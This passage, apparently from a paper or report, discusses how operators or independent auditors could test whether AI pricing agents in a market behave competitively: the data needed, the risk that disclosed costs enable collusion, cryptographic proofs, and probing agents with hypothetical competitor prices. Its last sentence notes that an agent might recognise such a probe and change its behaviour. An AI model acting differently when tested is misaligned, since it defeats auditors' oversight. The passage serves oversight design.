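An equilibrium test also needs information that a log of actions does not contain. For the payoff test, sellers would have to disclose their costs, and someone would have to estimate demand at prices that nobody charged. For the strategy test, sellers would have to disclose the probability of each price before drawing it, or the model version and inputs needed to estimate that probability. Competitors could use this information to coordinate, so it should go only to the operator or an independent auditor. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove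 a claim, such as that it has enough money for a purchase, without revealing the details. A seller might similarly be able to prove that its cost lies within a range, but the operator would still need evidence that the underlying accounts were accurate.

Lee and Park caution that even market-level data may not show which agent caused an anomaly. They suggest also giving an agent hypothetical competitor prices and recording its responses. This test could reveal how a seller would react to a price cut that never happened, but it may fail if the agent recognises the probe and changes its behaviour.
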